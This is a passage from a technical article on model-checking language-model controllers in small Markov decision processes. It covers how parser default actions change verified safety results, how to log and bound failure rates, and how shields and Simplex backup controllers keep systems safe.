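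With STAY as the default, the taxi is stuck at (1, 2). The equation for this state is x = x, which any number satisfies, so the checker needs the rule about zeros. No path leads from (1, 2) to an empty tank, so the rule sets x to 0.

If the default action is chosen at random, the chain must include every action that might be chosen, weighted by its probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes this construction for trained networks that choose actions at random, and it would also suit a model that fails at random. If each action has probability 1/3, then x = 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × x, so x = 1/2.

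| Default | P(F empty) | P(F station) |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0 | 1 |
| RIGHT | 1 | 0 |
| STAY | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The model and its outputs are the same in all four rows, but changing one line of the parser's code raises the verified probability of running dry from 0 to 1.

The STAY taxi passes the safety check but never arrives. To catch this, the user has to check for arrival too, for example with PCTL's "until" operator. The formula P(¬empty U station) is the probability that the taxi reaches the station without running out of fuel first.

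The proof for LEFT also does not cover RIGHT, so anyone who later changes the default needs a new chain. The RIGHT chain contains the state (2, 1), which the LEFT chain never reaches, so the tool has never run the model on the prompt for that state.

### Five small models from 2025

Gross and colleagues checked five open models in three small worlds. They computed the probability of running out of fuel in the taxi problem, of falling through a hole in the ice in Frozen Lake, and of losing all money and stocks in the stock market. They compared the models with networks trained by reinforcement learning. The models were small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so the results describe that year's small models and are weak evidence about current ones.

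| Controller | Taxi: P(F empty) | Frozen Lake: P(F water) | Stock market: P(F bankruptcy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| llama3.2:3b | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| gemma3:4b | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Gross and colleagues also counted "invalid or faulty" actions. Among the runs that finished, only deepseek-r1:1.5b in the taxi problem produced any, with two. This model, the smallest of the five, tied for the best result in the taxi problem and was the only one that needed the parser to handle such actions.

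The chain for that result has six states and six transitions, so each state has exactly one next state, and the chain is a single path that ends in a loop. In Gross's description of what appears to be the same benchmark, every action outside the fuel station uses one unit of fuel. A loop that avoided the station would therefore empty the tank, so this taxi must keep visiting the station or stay there. It probably never delivers a passenger, because one delivery uses a full tank of ten units and six states are too few for that. The prompt asked only that the taxi reach the station and not run out of fuel. For the three models whose taxis ran out of fuel, the chain has eleven states, which fits a taxi that burns ten units without refuelling.

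On a path without branches, every run passes through every state. If the two faulty actions came from two of the six states, then the parser supplied the action in a third of the states in every run. Gross and colleagues confirm that failed extractions invoked default actions, but they don't report which action was the default or in which states it ran. We can't tell from the published numbers whether the default action drove the taxi to the station or made no difference to the result.

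### A default chosen by the alphabet

Formal definitions differ on whether a policy may choose an unavailable action. Gross and colleagues use a definition that allows any action in Act. Volk and colleagues require the action to be available in the current state, as does Gross in the 2026 paper. The stricter definition avoids dead ends in the chain, but software has to enforce it.

The controller in Gross's paper is a small neural network that outputs one score per action. If the highest-scoring action isn't available, COOL-MC executes the available action whose name comes first alphabetically. The paper states this rule openly and includes it in the prompt for the language model that designs the network. When a network misses its requirement, the feedback first lists the states in which the network picked an unavailable action.

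There is no evidence that the 2025 experiments used this rule. Their parser had its own default, and the rule for networks covers only unavailable actions, since a list of scores can't be malformed.

In the stock market problem, the alphabetical rule would even contradict the prompt, under which an illegal choice counts as HOLD. If SELL is unavailable to a trader who owns no shares, the rule replaces an illegal SELL with BUY whenever the trader can afford a share, because BUY comes before HOLD in the alphabet.

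The rule happens to work in the taxi example when it is also applied to malformed outputs. At (1, 2) all three actions are available, LEFT comes first alphabetically, and the taxi reaches the station. Now suppose a programmer renames LEFT and RIGHT to WEST and EAST, without changing the road, the fuel or the station. If the model still fails in the same state, the rule picks EAST because it now comes first. The taxi then drives away from the station, and P(F empty) rises from 0 to 1. Translating LEFT and RIGHT into French, as GAUCHE and DROITE, would have the same effect.

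Renaming the actions of an MDP doesn't change its structure or the best achievable probability, but it can change which action an alphabetical default selects. Such a default is reproducible, which helps with verification, but it is otherwise arbitrary.

### Frozen Lake with a model that never answers

In Frozen Lake, one can calculate what a default action does on its own. The agent starts in cell 0 of a four-by-four grid and should reach cell 15. Each step goes in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. If a step would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is.

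Suppose a model never produces a parseable answer and the parser always returns the same default. The grid below shows the holes and the probability of reaching the goal from each cell when the default is DOWN.

| Cell | Cell | Cell | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: 0.049 | 1: 0.035 | 2: 0.055 | 3: 0.027 |
| 4: 0.064 | 5: hole | 6: 0.103 | 7: hole |
| 8: 0.128 | 9: 0.256 | 10: 0.308 | 11: hole |
| 12: hole | 13: 0.333 | 14: 0.667 | 15: goal |

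With UP, the border blocks the upward move from the top row, so the agent can only drift left or right. The agent never leaves this row, which has no holes, so P(F water) = 0 and the agent never reaches the goal.

**LEFT.** The agent stays in the leftmost column, drifting up and down. From any cell there, three downward slips in a row, with probability 1/27, are enough to land it in the hole at 12. Over unlimited steps this is certain to happen, so P(F water) = 1.

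**DOWN.** The agent moves down, left or right and never up, which makes it possible to solve the grid row by row from the bottom. Let g(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from cell s. In the bottom row,

g(14) = (g(14) + g(13) + 1) / 3 and g(13) = (g(13) + 0 + g(14)) / 3.

The 1 stands for the goal next to cell 14 and the 0 for the hole next to cell 13. The solution is g(14) = 2/3 and g(13) = 1/3. Substituting these values into the equations for the row above, such as g(9) = (g(13) + g(8) + g(10)) / 3, gives g(8) = 5/39, g(9) = 10/39 and g(10) = 12/39. Repeating this for the next two rows gives g(0) = 9/182. Every run ends at the goal or in a hole, so P(F water) = 1 − 9/182 = 173/182, or about 0.95.

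With **RIGHT**, the agent can now drift up as well as down, so all eleven cells have to be solved together. From cell 3 the agent eventually falls into the hole at 7, because the border blocks the other two moves. Solving gives g(0) = 43/1365 and P(F water) = 1322/1365, or about 0.97.

The trained network has a 0.18 probability of falling into the water. That is about the lowest possible for a controller that maximises its chance of reaching the goal, because Gross gives 0.822 as the highest possible probability of reaching it. A broken model with the default UP nevertheless scores better on the safety query. The alphabetical rule would make DOWN the default, because every direction is available everywhere on this grid, and the same broken model would then fall into the water in 95 per cent of runs.

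In the 2025 results, Mistral's agent never reached the frisbee that marks the goal in Frozen Lake, although its 0 looks like the one success in that column. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is what always going UP produces, with two transitions from each corner of the top row and three from each cell in between. No other policy on this grid avoids the water with only four reachable cells, so the agent must have gone UP in every cell it could reach.

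Llama's row (0.97, 17 states, 38 transitions) also matches a policy that always goes RIGHT, although other policies might give the same rounded figures.

If Mistral had produced only unparseable apologies and the parser's default had been UP, Storm would have received the same chain and returned the same probability of 0. Only the count of faulty actions distinguishes the two cases. Mistral's count was zero, so the parser accepted UP as the model's own answer every time. Without that count, readers could not tell from the published probability whether the actions came from the model or the default.

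### What the proof covers

A result like the taxi's 0 can be read as a sound proof about the controller, or as misleading because the language model made no usable choice in some of the states.

The proof is sound for the executed policy because the chain includes the taxi's action in every reachable state, including default actions. The passenger is equally safe whichever component chose the action, and a designer may have made the default cautious on purpose.

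A safe result for the complete controller doesn't show that deepseek-r1:1.5b itself chooses safely, because the default action also affects the result. Gross and colleagues present their tool as a way to compare language models exactly, and their table lists each result under a model's name. They used the same encoder and parser for every model within a task, so the comparison between complete controllers is fair. But in the running example, a model that fails at (1, 2) gets a perfect score with one default and the worst possible score with another. If someone moves the model into software with a different default, the model will still fail in the same places, and the original result may no longer hold.

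The proof about the executed policy is therefore the right one for deciding whether to run this particular taxi, and it hardly matters how much of the proven result comes from the model. Someone choosing a model, or deciding whether to trust it in a new system, does need to know how much the model contributes.

A model checker could measure it at little extra cost. In a case study on maintaining bridges, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, attaches to each state of the chain a label with the action that the policy chose there, so that formulas can refer to actions. A tool for language models could attach the label "default" in the same way, to every state where the parser's default ran. Three queries would then be useful:

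- P(F default), the probability that the default runs at least once.
- P(¬default U station), the probability of arriving on the model's choices alone.
- P(¬default U empty), the probability that the model runs the tank dry before any default has run.

For the taxi in the running example with the default LEFT, P(F empty) is 0 and the taxi always arrives. But P(F default) is 1 and P(¬default U station) is 0, so it never arrives without first using the default. With the default RIGHT, P(F empty) is 1, so the tank always runs dry, but P(¬default U empty) is 0, so this never happens before the default has been used.

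The bridge study also swaps one action for another wherever the policy selects it, rebuilds the chain and verifies it again. If "default" is a separate action in the MDP, the same method could compare LEFT, RIGHT and STAY as defaults without touching the model's own choices. (A checker can also bound the result over all possible defaults at once.)

### When the deployed controller is a different one

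The proof no longer applies if the deployed software handles failures differently from the verified software, and some differences are easy to miss. In a more obvious case, a team verifies the taxi with LEFT as the default action but ships it with a library whose error handler returns STAY.

Time limits are one of them. The tool waits for the model, and deepseek-r1:1.5b took 15,276 seconds to build and check a Frozen Lake chain of 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. A deployed agent with a ten-second deadline would hardly ever get an answer from it. The agent would then mostly use the default action, but the verified chain doesn't include this fallback because the Frozen Lake run had no faulty actions.

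Retries can also make the deployed controller behave differently from the verified one. In a state where the seeded tool records the default action, a deployed version that samples its tokens at random may produce a valid action on a retry and run that instead. That action may well be better than the default, but nobody has verified it.

The model's output may also change between runs on the same input, even with a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives slightly different totals. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, even at temperature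 zero, which sometimes changes the parsed answer.

The size of the effect depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the outputs of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems across several hardware and software configurations. Over 90 per cent of outputs diverged with a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2 per cent with a 32-bit format. These outputs were long chains of reasoning, and differently worded chains often lead to the same answer. A one-word reply such as LEFT leaves much less room for divergence, unless the model reasons before it answers.

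Verification of ordinary neural networks has a similar problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a sound proof about a network's mathematical description need not hold for the deployed network, and that an attacker can hide behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment. Gross and colleagues' tool is less exposed to this in one respect, because it runs the real model instead of analysing a description of it, but its result applies only to the outputs the model gave on that machine.

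For small problems, an engineer could avoid this by deploying the policy as a table instead of running the model. Once the tool has finished, the policy is already a table with one action per reachable state, which takes 691 rows for Llama's stock trader. The system would then execute exactly what Storm checked, including the default actions, but the controller would have no action for any state outside the table.

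### Memory and larger worlds

The method requires a memoryless policy, and some default actions aren't memoryless. "Repeat the last action" depends on what the taxi did one step earlier, which the state (1, 2) doesn't record. A rule that ends the game after two invalid outputs in a row needs a counter. The modeller can still verify such rules by adding the missing information to the state. For the taxi, storing the last action multiplies the number of states by up to three.

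Verification is much harder when the prompt contains the agent's whole history. If the agent has four possible moves, including just the last five in the prompt multiplies the number of states by up to 4⁵ = 1,024, and each state needs its own call to the model. Llama took roughly one second per state in the stock market problem. At that rate, a chain of a million states would take more than eleven days to build without parallel calls.

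The proof is also only as good as the MDP and the requirement, which somebody has to write. The transition probabilities in Gross's bridge study are invented, and the paper warns against taking its figures at face value. The modeller also has to describe what the machine really does in response to a default action. If STAY leaves the modelled taxi in place while the real one rolls on, the proof does not apply to the real taxi.

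Language models can't yet write these descriptions reliably. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable, preserves the meaning of the requirement, and leaves the agent useful. They rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

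### Moving the language model out of the loop

In the newer work by Gross, a small neural network chooses the actions instead of the language model. The language model reads the PRISM model and the requirement and writes all the network's weights. COOL-MC builds the network's chain, and Storm checks it. If the requirement fails, the language model gets the result and edits the weights.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each did this three times in each of three worlds. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, including a 0.822 probability of reaching the goal in Frozen Lake. These results are much better than those of the 2025 models, but the task was also different, and Frozen Lake is so well known that solutions may have been in the training data.

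Malformed outputs also do little harm in this arrangement, because they occur while no taxi is moving. Of DeepSeek's 67 answers across all experiments, 32 described a network of the wrong shape, typically a matrix with 31 or 33 rows instead of 32. The software rejected these answers and prompted DeepSeek again. The finished network scores every action in every state, so the only remaining default is the alphabetical rule for unavailable actions. The weights no longer change, and anyone can repeat the check.

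The experiments also show why checking single decisions can't replace checking whole runs. One requirement was that the taxi finish two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. Correcting the network with a list of optimal actions raised that share to 98.4 per cent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The few remaining mistakes were evidently in states that the taxi visits. Gross and Spieker (2026) warn in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* that language models may similarly name the best action in individual states and still fail to reach the goal when they act as the controller.

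Gross then took the six networks written for two taxi jobs, all of which complete both jobs with probability 1, and checked them unchanged on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two fail in states where two jobs are already done. The two-job check had ended each run on reaching such a state, so it had never covered what the networks do there.

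## Measuring failures and bounding their effect

The taxi's verified chain contains one recorded output per state, but a deployed model may fail at position 1 on some runs and output LEFT on others. The designer then has to measure from logs how often the model fails and how much harm the default action does.

### What to record

A useful log entry for the taxi's failed decision at position 1 would look like this.

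| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | position 1, fuel 2 |
| Prompt | the full text, exactly as sent |
| First output | "The taxi should head for the station" |
| Parse result | ⊥, malformed |
| Retry | same output, ⊥ |
| Executed action | RIGHT |
| Source of the action | default |
| Versions | model, parser and default rule |

Records of a controller's actions can easily omit whether the model or the surrounding software produced each one. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had twelve language models play Chinese chess endgames, each from a position in which the model could force checkmate. The game records are unusually complete, with every prompt, every output and the legal moves at each turn. But they also contained 423 entries that the software added when a player forfeited, each repeating the previous move. Chai and colleagues discarded these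 entries before replaying the games. A simple count of executed moves would have credited them to the models.

The opponent also had a default, a simpler program that replaced the usual chess engine whenever the engine couldn't load a position. The log recorded the type of opponent only at the start of each game, so Chai and colleagues had to infer which program had made which move. The engine failed to load only two of the 119 positions, but 39 of the models' 178 wins in the main setting came from those two.

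Logging the exact prompt matters because the encoder can be wrong. A bug made the "check" field read "No" in all 57,000 messages that included the field, even when a king was in check. Chai and colleagues could correct the results using the saved positions, but they could not determine from any log how the models would have played with the right information.

Requests that never produce an output need to be recorded too. In these experiments, requests that ran out of connection retries left no record, and the scores exclude games that ended in a server error or a timeout. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing chess skill, but a controller's failure rate should include such cases, because a taxi still needs a command when the server times out.

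### Failure rates before and after retries

Chai and colleagues tested each model in two settings. In one, every message included the current board and a list of legal moves. In the other, the model received the board only at the start and had to keep track of the position on its own. In both settings, a turn normally allowed three rejected actions and five responses in a row without a command, and a model that used up either allowance lost the game. The table gives the share of games each model lost this way, out of 357 per setting.

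| Model | Board and legal moves every turn | Board at the start only |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8% | 93.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.2% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
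| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5% | 3.4% |

The average in the first setting is 2.7 per cent, but nearly four fifths of that comes from Qwen 3.7 Max. The other eleven models average about 0.65 per cent. Although Qwen was an unreliable controller, it won more of these games than most of the other models.

The average failure rate in the second setting is 27.6 per cent, partly because the prompt described the standard opening position although every game began from an endgame. Of the first-turn moves that the software rejected, 70.5 per cent would have been legal only in the standard opening. When Chai and colleagues corrected the prompt but still withheld the board, GPT-5.5 won 38.1 per cent of games on positions it had solved before, compared with 9.5 per cent with the faulty prompt. These failure rates therefore apply to the executed policy, including the encoder, rather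 than to the models alone.

They also count only the failures that remain after retries. In the second setting, the software rejected 5.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's calls, but the model forfeited only 0.6 per cent of its games, because it recovered from at least 88 per cent of rejections. The software rejected 92.9 per cent of Mistral Large 3's calls, and the model recovered from fewer than 5 per cent of those rejections. A controller that used GPT-5.5 but couldn't make a second call would face the 5.6 per cent failure rate.

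Papers don't always make clear whether they count invalid first outputs or only the errors that remain after correction. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) analysed 142 failed runs by agents doing tasks such as booking flights and managing files. Its taxonomy leaves out errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome, such as wrong command syntax. This suits a study of why tasks fail, but readers can't use its counts to estimate how often a first output is invalid.

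In the object-sorting game of Peng and colleagues, a checker took four candidate actions from the model and executed the first one that passed. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51 to 80 per cent with the checker, which corrected 17.42 per cent of the model's responses. That figure includes some valid but unwise actions, because the checker also tested moves against the clues an agent had. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the correction rate is still worth reporting, because without it a reader would credit the whole 80 per cent to GPT-4o.

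### How the scoring rule changes a ranking

Suppose agent A wins 60 per cent of the games in which all its outputs are valid, but one in five of its games contains an invalid output. Agent B wins half its games and never produces an invalid output. Which agent scores higher depends on how the benchmark handles A's invalid outputs. The chances in the third column are assumptions, except for the zeros.

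| Response to an invalid output | Benchmark or software with such a rule | A's chance in an affected game | A's overall score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | Kolasani and colleagues, after three attempts | 0 | 48% | B |
| End of the episode | ARC Prize's reference agent | 0 | 48% | B |
| Random action | ARC Prize's sample parser | 20% | 52% | A |
| Lost turn | Ge and colleagues' swapping puzzle | 40% | 56% | A |
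| Exclusion from the results | *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, for single rounds | none | 60% | A |

The right rule depends on the real system. A forfeit makes sense if an invalid output would crash the system, and a lost turn makes sense if the system can wait. A ranking can mislead someone choosing a model if its rule for invalid outputs differs from their own system's default.

With the board in view, Qwen 3.7 Max won 22 of 357 games and forfeited 91, while GPT-5.5 won 32. Excluding the forfeited games raises Qwen's score from 6.2 to 8.3 per cent, still below GPT-5.5's 9.0. If the software had instead made a default move and let play continue, Qwen would have needed 11 wins from those 91 games to overtake GPT-5.5. At a rate of 8.3 per cent it would have won seven or eight, so the forfeit rule probably wasn't what kept it out of second place, though the margin is thin.

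In *ChessArena* (2025), where language models play full games of chess, 31.1 per cent of decisive games ended because a model failed to give a legal move, and 25.2 per cent ended in checkmate. GPT-4.1 forfeited many games even when the prompt listed the legal moves. A ranking based on such games measures the ability to produce legal moves at least as much as the ability to play well. Kolasani and colleagues record the reason for each loss, so readers can separate losses caused by illegal moves from losses caused by poor play.

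The prompt should also describe the rule accurately. Chai and colleagues' prompt said that a player who took too many actions in one turn would have a move forced on it, but the software ended the game instead. Twenty-five games ended this way in the setting with the board in view. The prompt gave the model less reason to finish its turn quickly than if it had said the player would lose.

### What a clean test proves

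Suppose a controller makes 300 decisions in a test and none of its outputs is invalid. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99 per cent.

After n trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

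Dependent trials give a weaker bound on the failure rate than the same number of independent ones. GPT-5.5 had no forfeits in 357 games, which were three attempts at each of 119 positions. If all the games were independent, the upper bound on its forfeit rate is 0.84 per cent. If the three attempts at each position always went the same way, there were only 119 independent trials and the bound is 2.5 per cent. The right figure is probably in between. The check of the FAST tokenizer has the same weakness, because its 300 windows came from only nine demonstrations. Running the same prompt 300 times with a fixed seed on a deterministic system amounts to a single trial.

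An average failure rate also does not show where the failures occur. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on single positions from the board game Ludo. Qwen-2.5-7B made an illegal move in about 40 per cent of positions on average, but made none in the three categories where the die shows a six and the model has a simple choice between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one. A test of only those categories would have found no illegal moves. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed below 1 per cent on average, but their failures could also be concentrated in particular positions. A 1 per cent failure rate can mean a small chance of failure in every state, or certain failure in one state that makes up a hundredth of the test.

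A random sample may miss such a state. If the taxi's critical state accounts for one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 300 prompts will miss it with probability 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. The designer should therefore list the states in which a wrong default would do serious harm and test each separately, enough times to establish the required bound.

### From failure rate to harm

Let e be the failure rate after retries, and h the chance that the default action does harm when it runs. A single decision then leads to harm with probability e × h. If e and h are the same at every step and the steps are independent, the controller gets through n steps without harm with probability (1 − e × h)^n. The probability of at least one harmful default is therefore

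P(harm within n steps) = 1 − (1 − e × h)^n.

For h = 0.2 and n = 100, the three failure rates from the retry example give very different results.

| Failure rate after retries, e | P(harm within 100 steps) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The formula leaves out the harm from valid but unwise actions and from wrong extractions, neither of which triggers the default.

Treating failures as independent is a strong assumption. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) notes that language models are known to get stuck repeating rejected moves, even after the software tells them the move was illegal. In the games that Chai and colleagues' models played without board updates and failed to win, the software rejected about 29 per cent of calls in the first quarter of the game and 33 per cent in the last. In the games they won, it rejected 6.7 per cent overall. Failures therefore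 cluster in certain games, partly because some models are weaker than others.

A designer who doubts independence can use n × e × h as an upper bound, where e × h is the average chance of harm per step in real runs. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. In the example the bounds are 20, 10 and 0.2 per cent, which are close to the figures that assume independence. When failures cluster, the real probability can be far lower. If one taxi in a hundred always fails and the others never do, about 1 per cent of taxis come to harm within 100 steps instead of 18 per cent, although the taxi that always fails is almost certain to be harmed.

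A worse error is to measure h in random states instead of the states where the model fails. Suppose a taxi spends 1 per cent of its steps, at random, on a level crossing. The model always fails there, and the default STAY always does harm there, but neither happens anywhere else. A tester who tries STAY in random states finds that it does harm 1 per cent of the time. With e = 0.01 and h = 0.01, the formula gives a 1 per cent chance of harm over 100 steps. But the model fails only on the crossing, so h is 1 and the chance is actually 63 per cent.

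### A taxi that fails at random

In the running example, the model always failed at (1, 2). Suppose instead that at position 1 its output is invalid with probability q and LEFT otherwise, and that failures on separate visits are independent.

With RIGHT as the default and three units of fuel, a single failure still empties the tank, so P(F empty) = q.

With five units of fuel, the taxi first reaches position 1 with four left. A failure there sends it to position 2 and back, which uses two units, and it then gets a second chance. Only a second failure empties the tank before the station, so P(F empty) = q² if the failures are independent. For q = 1 per cent, the two extra units reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But the two prompts at position 1 differ only in the fuel reading. If something they share causes the first failure, a second may almost always follow, and the extra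 fuel then helps very little.

With STAY as the default, the taxi remains at position 1 and the software queries the model again. The probability x of arriving satisfies

x = (1 − q) × 1 + q × x,

which gives x = 1 for any q below 1. The taxi always arrives, after 1/(1 − q) attempts on average. If a fixed seed makes the model repeat its output, however, a taxi that fails once fails forever and never arrives. Over many seeds, a share q of taxis would be stuck, even though the failure rate on the first visit is the same in both cases.

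This also shows how sampling and model checking can work together. Suppose P(F empty) must be at most 0.01. For the taxi with three units, q must then be at most 0.01 at (1, 2), and about 300 clean trials with that one prompt support this at 95 per cent confidence. For the taxi with five units, q can be as high as 0.1 at each of two states, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If failures at the two states are independent, 36 clean trials for each prompt are enough.

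### A bound for an unknown default

Sometimes nobody knows which default the deployed software will use, or the team hasn't chosen one yet. The modeller can then leave the action open in every state where the model's output is invalid. The result is an MDP with choices only in those states, and a model checker can compute the smallest and largest probability over all possible choices. In a failing state, the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state is

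x_max(s) = the maximum, over all a in Act(s), of the sum over s′ of Tr(s, a)(s′) × x_max(s′).

The smallest uses a minimum instead. In every other state, the model's own action determines the equation, as before. The tool has to run the model in every state that any default could lead to, and there may be many more of these states than a single chain contains.

For the taxi that starts with three units and always fails at (1, 2), P(F empty) is 0 if the default action is LEFT and 1 if it is RIGHT. The analysis therefore gives bounds of 0 and 1, and we can't conclude anything about safety from them without knowing the default.

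The bound is more useful when the controller has some slack. Suppose the taxi has five units of fuel and the model fails only at (1, 4). LEFT takes the taxi to the station. RIGHT takes it away and back to (1, 2), where the model outputs LEFT. STAY uses no fuel. The maximum of P(F empty) is now 0, so the tank can't become empty under any default, including a random one. The taxi might still never arrive, because if the default is STAY, it remains at (1, 4) forever.

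If the maximum is below the permitted limit, any available default meets the requirement. If the minimum is above the limit, no default does, and the designer has to change the model's choices. With a random failure at (1, 2), the range runs from 0 to q, so the 300 clean trials bound the risk at about 1 per cent whichever default the software uses. These results don't cover a default that is outside the MDP, such as a crash that leaves a car rolling.

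Gross and colleagues' tool fixes every choice before passing the chain to Storm, so their results don't include such a range. For their taxi with two faulty actions, the range would show whether the default action mattered. If the minimum and maximum probabilities of running out of fuel were both 0, the model's other choices would have been enough to prevent it, whatever the default action.

### The same prompt on a shared server

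Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs on a shared server. The batch size varies with the server's load and affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding and so slightly changes the scores. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down both times, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies varying batch size as the usual cause of differing outputs.

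The calculations that produce a token give exactly the same result when the whole batch of requests is the same. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the popular explanation that language model outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A user can still get different outputs from the same prompt, because the user doesn't control the other requests in the batch.

In their experiment, a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. These calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

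A controller that outputs only LEFT would have finished long before the 103rd token, so this experiment doesn't show that short answers vary much. But if "LEFT" and "The" have almost equal scores at (1, 2), the taxi's failure could depend on the server's traffic. A test on a quiet server at night might record no failures, but many taxis could then fail at once during the morning rush. Trials should therefore cover the server loads that the deployed system will have. A team that runs its own server can use batch-independent calculations instead, but a new chip or software version may still change the outputs.

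### What to test again

Good results before a change are weak evidence of performance after it. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models in one environment and tested them in others. One training environment, BabyAI, is a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. After training there, the seven-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop without such a list, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list and could no longer produce valid actions without it. That can't fully explain the results, because the three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training. Both models had improved in BabyAI, so improvement there did not predict which model would get worse on WebShop.

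How much a team has to repeat depends on which part of the executed policy it changes.

| Change | What to test again | What the team can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including further training, a provider's update or a new number format | Parser accuracy on newly labelled outputs, failure rates before and after retries, harm from the default in the states that now fail, and the whole verified chain | The MDP, the safety requirement and the list of critical states |
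| Prompt, including the state encoder, error messages and the list of actions | The same as for a new model, since any output may change | The same as for a new model |
| Parser | All saved outputs, with a person checking each result that differs. If an action changes in any reachable state, the chain from that state onwards | The old chain, if the model is deterministic and every reachable state keeps its action |
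| Default action | The harm it does in each failing state, the chain from those states onwards, and the failure rate in states that only the new default reaches | The model's recorded outputs, and any bound that already holds for all defaults |

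## Shields and backup controllers

If a safety claim depends on what the language model outputs, the team has to repeat its tests whenever the model or prompt changes. An engineer can avoid much of this work by adding a component that keeps the system safe whatever the language model outputs. This component needs a correct model of the environment and has to intervene early enough, but it doesn't have to predict the language model's outputs.

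### Two failures, then a third

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its controller issues a command every half second, and the default action after an invalid output is "keep speed". The brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres,

where v is the speed and b the braking. Each failed cycle uses 10 metres. After two failures the car has 40 metres left and can still stop. A third leaves it with 30 metres. Even if the model then outputs BRAKE at once, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second.

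A state is recoverable if some way of acting from it still avoids every unsafe state. If braking is the only escape, this car's state is recoverable when the distance d is at least v²/2b. The backup has to take over before the car leaves the recoverable states, so the check concerns where the car will be at the end of the next cycle. With cycles of length T, "keep speed" is allowed only if

d − vT ≥ v² / 2b, or d ≥ vT + v² / 2b.

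The threshold here is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. "Keep speed" passes at 60 and 50 metres. It fails at 40 metres, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops 6.7 metres short of the obstacle. If the brakes take r seconds to respond, the threshold rises by vr.

Every command needs its own calculation. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one cycle uses 10.25 metres and leaves the car at 21 metres per second, and it then needs 36.75 metres to stop. The threshold for accelerating is therefore 47 metres, so at 45 metres the car may keep its speed but not accelerate.

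### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers used this idea long before language models. Lui Sha described one version, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex, unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. In a 2008 dissertation, Crenshaw describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms while keeping the safety of one and the features of the other.

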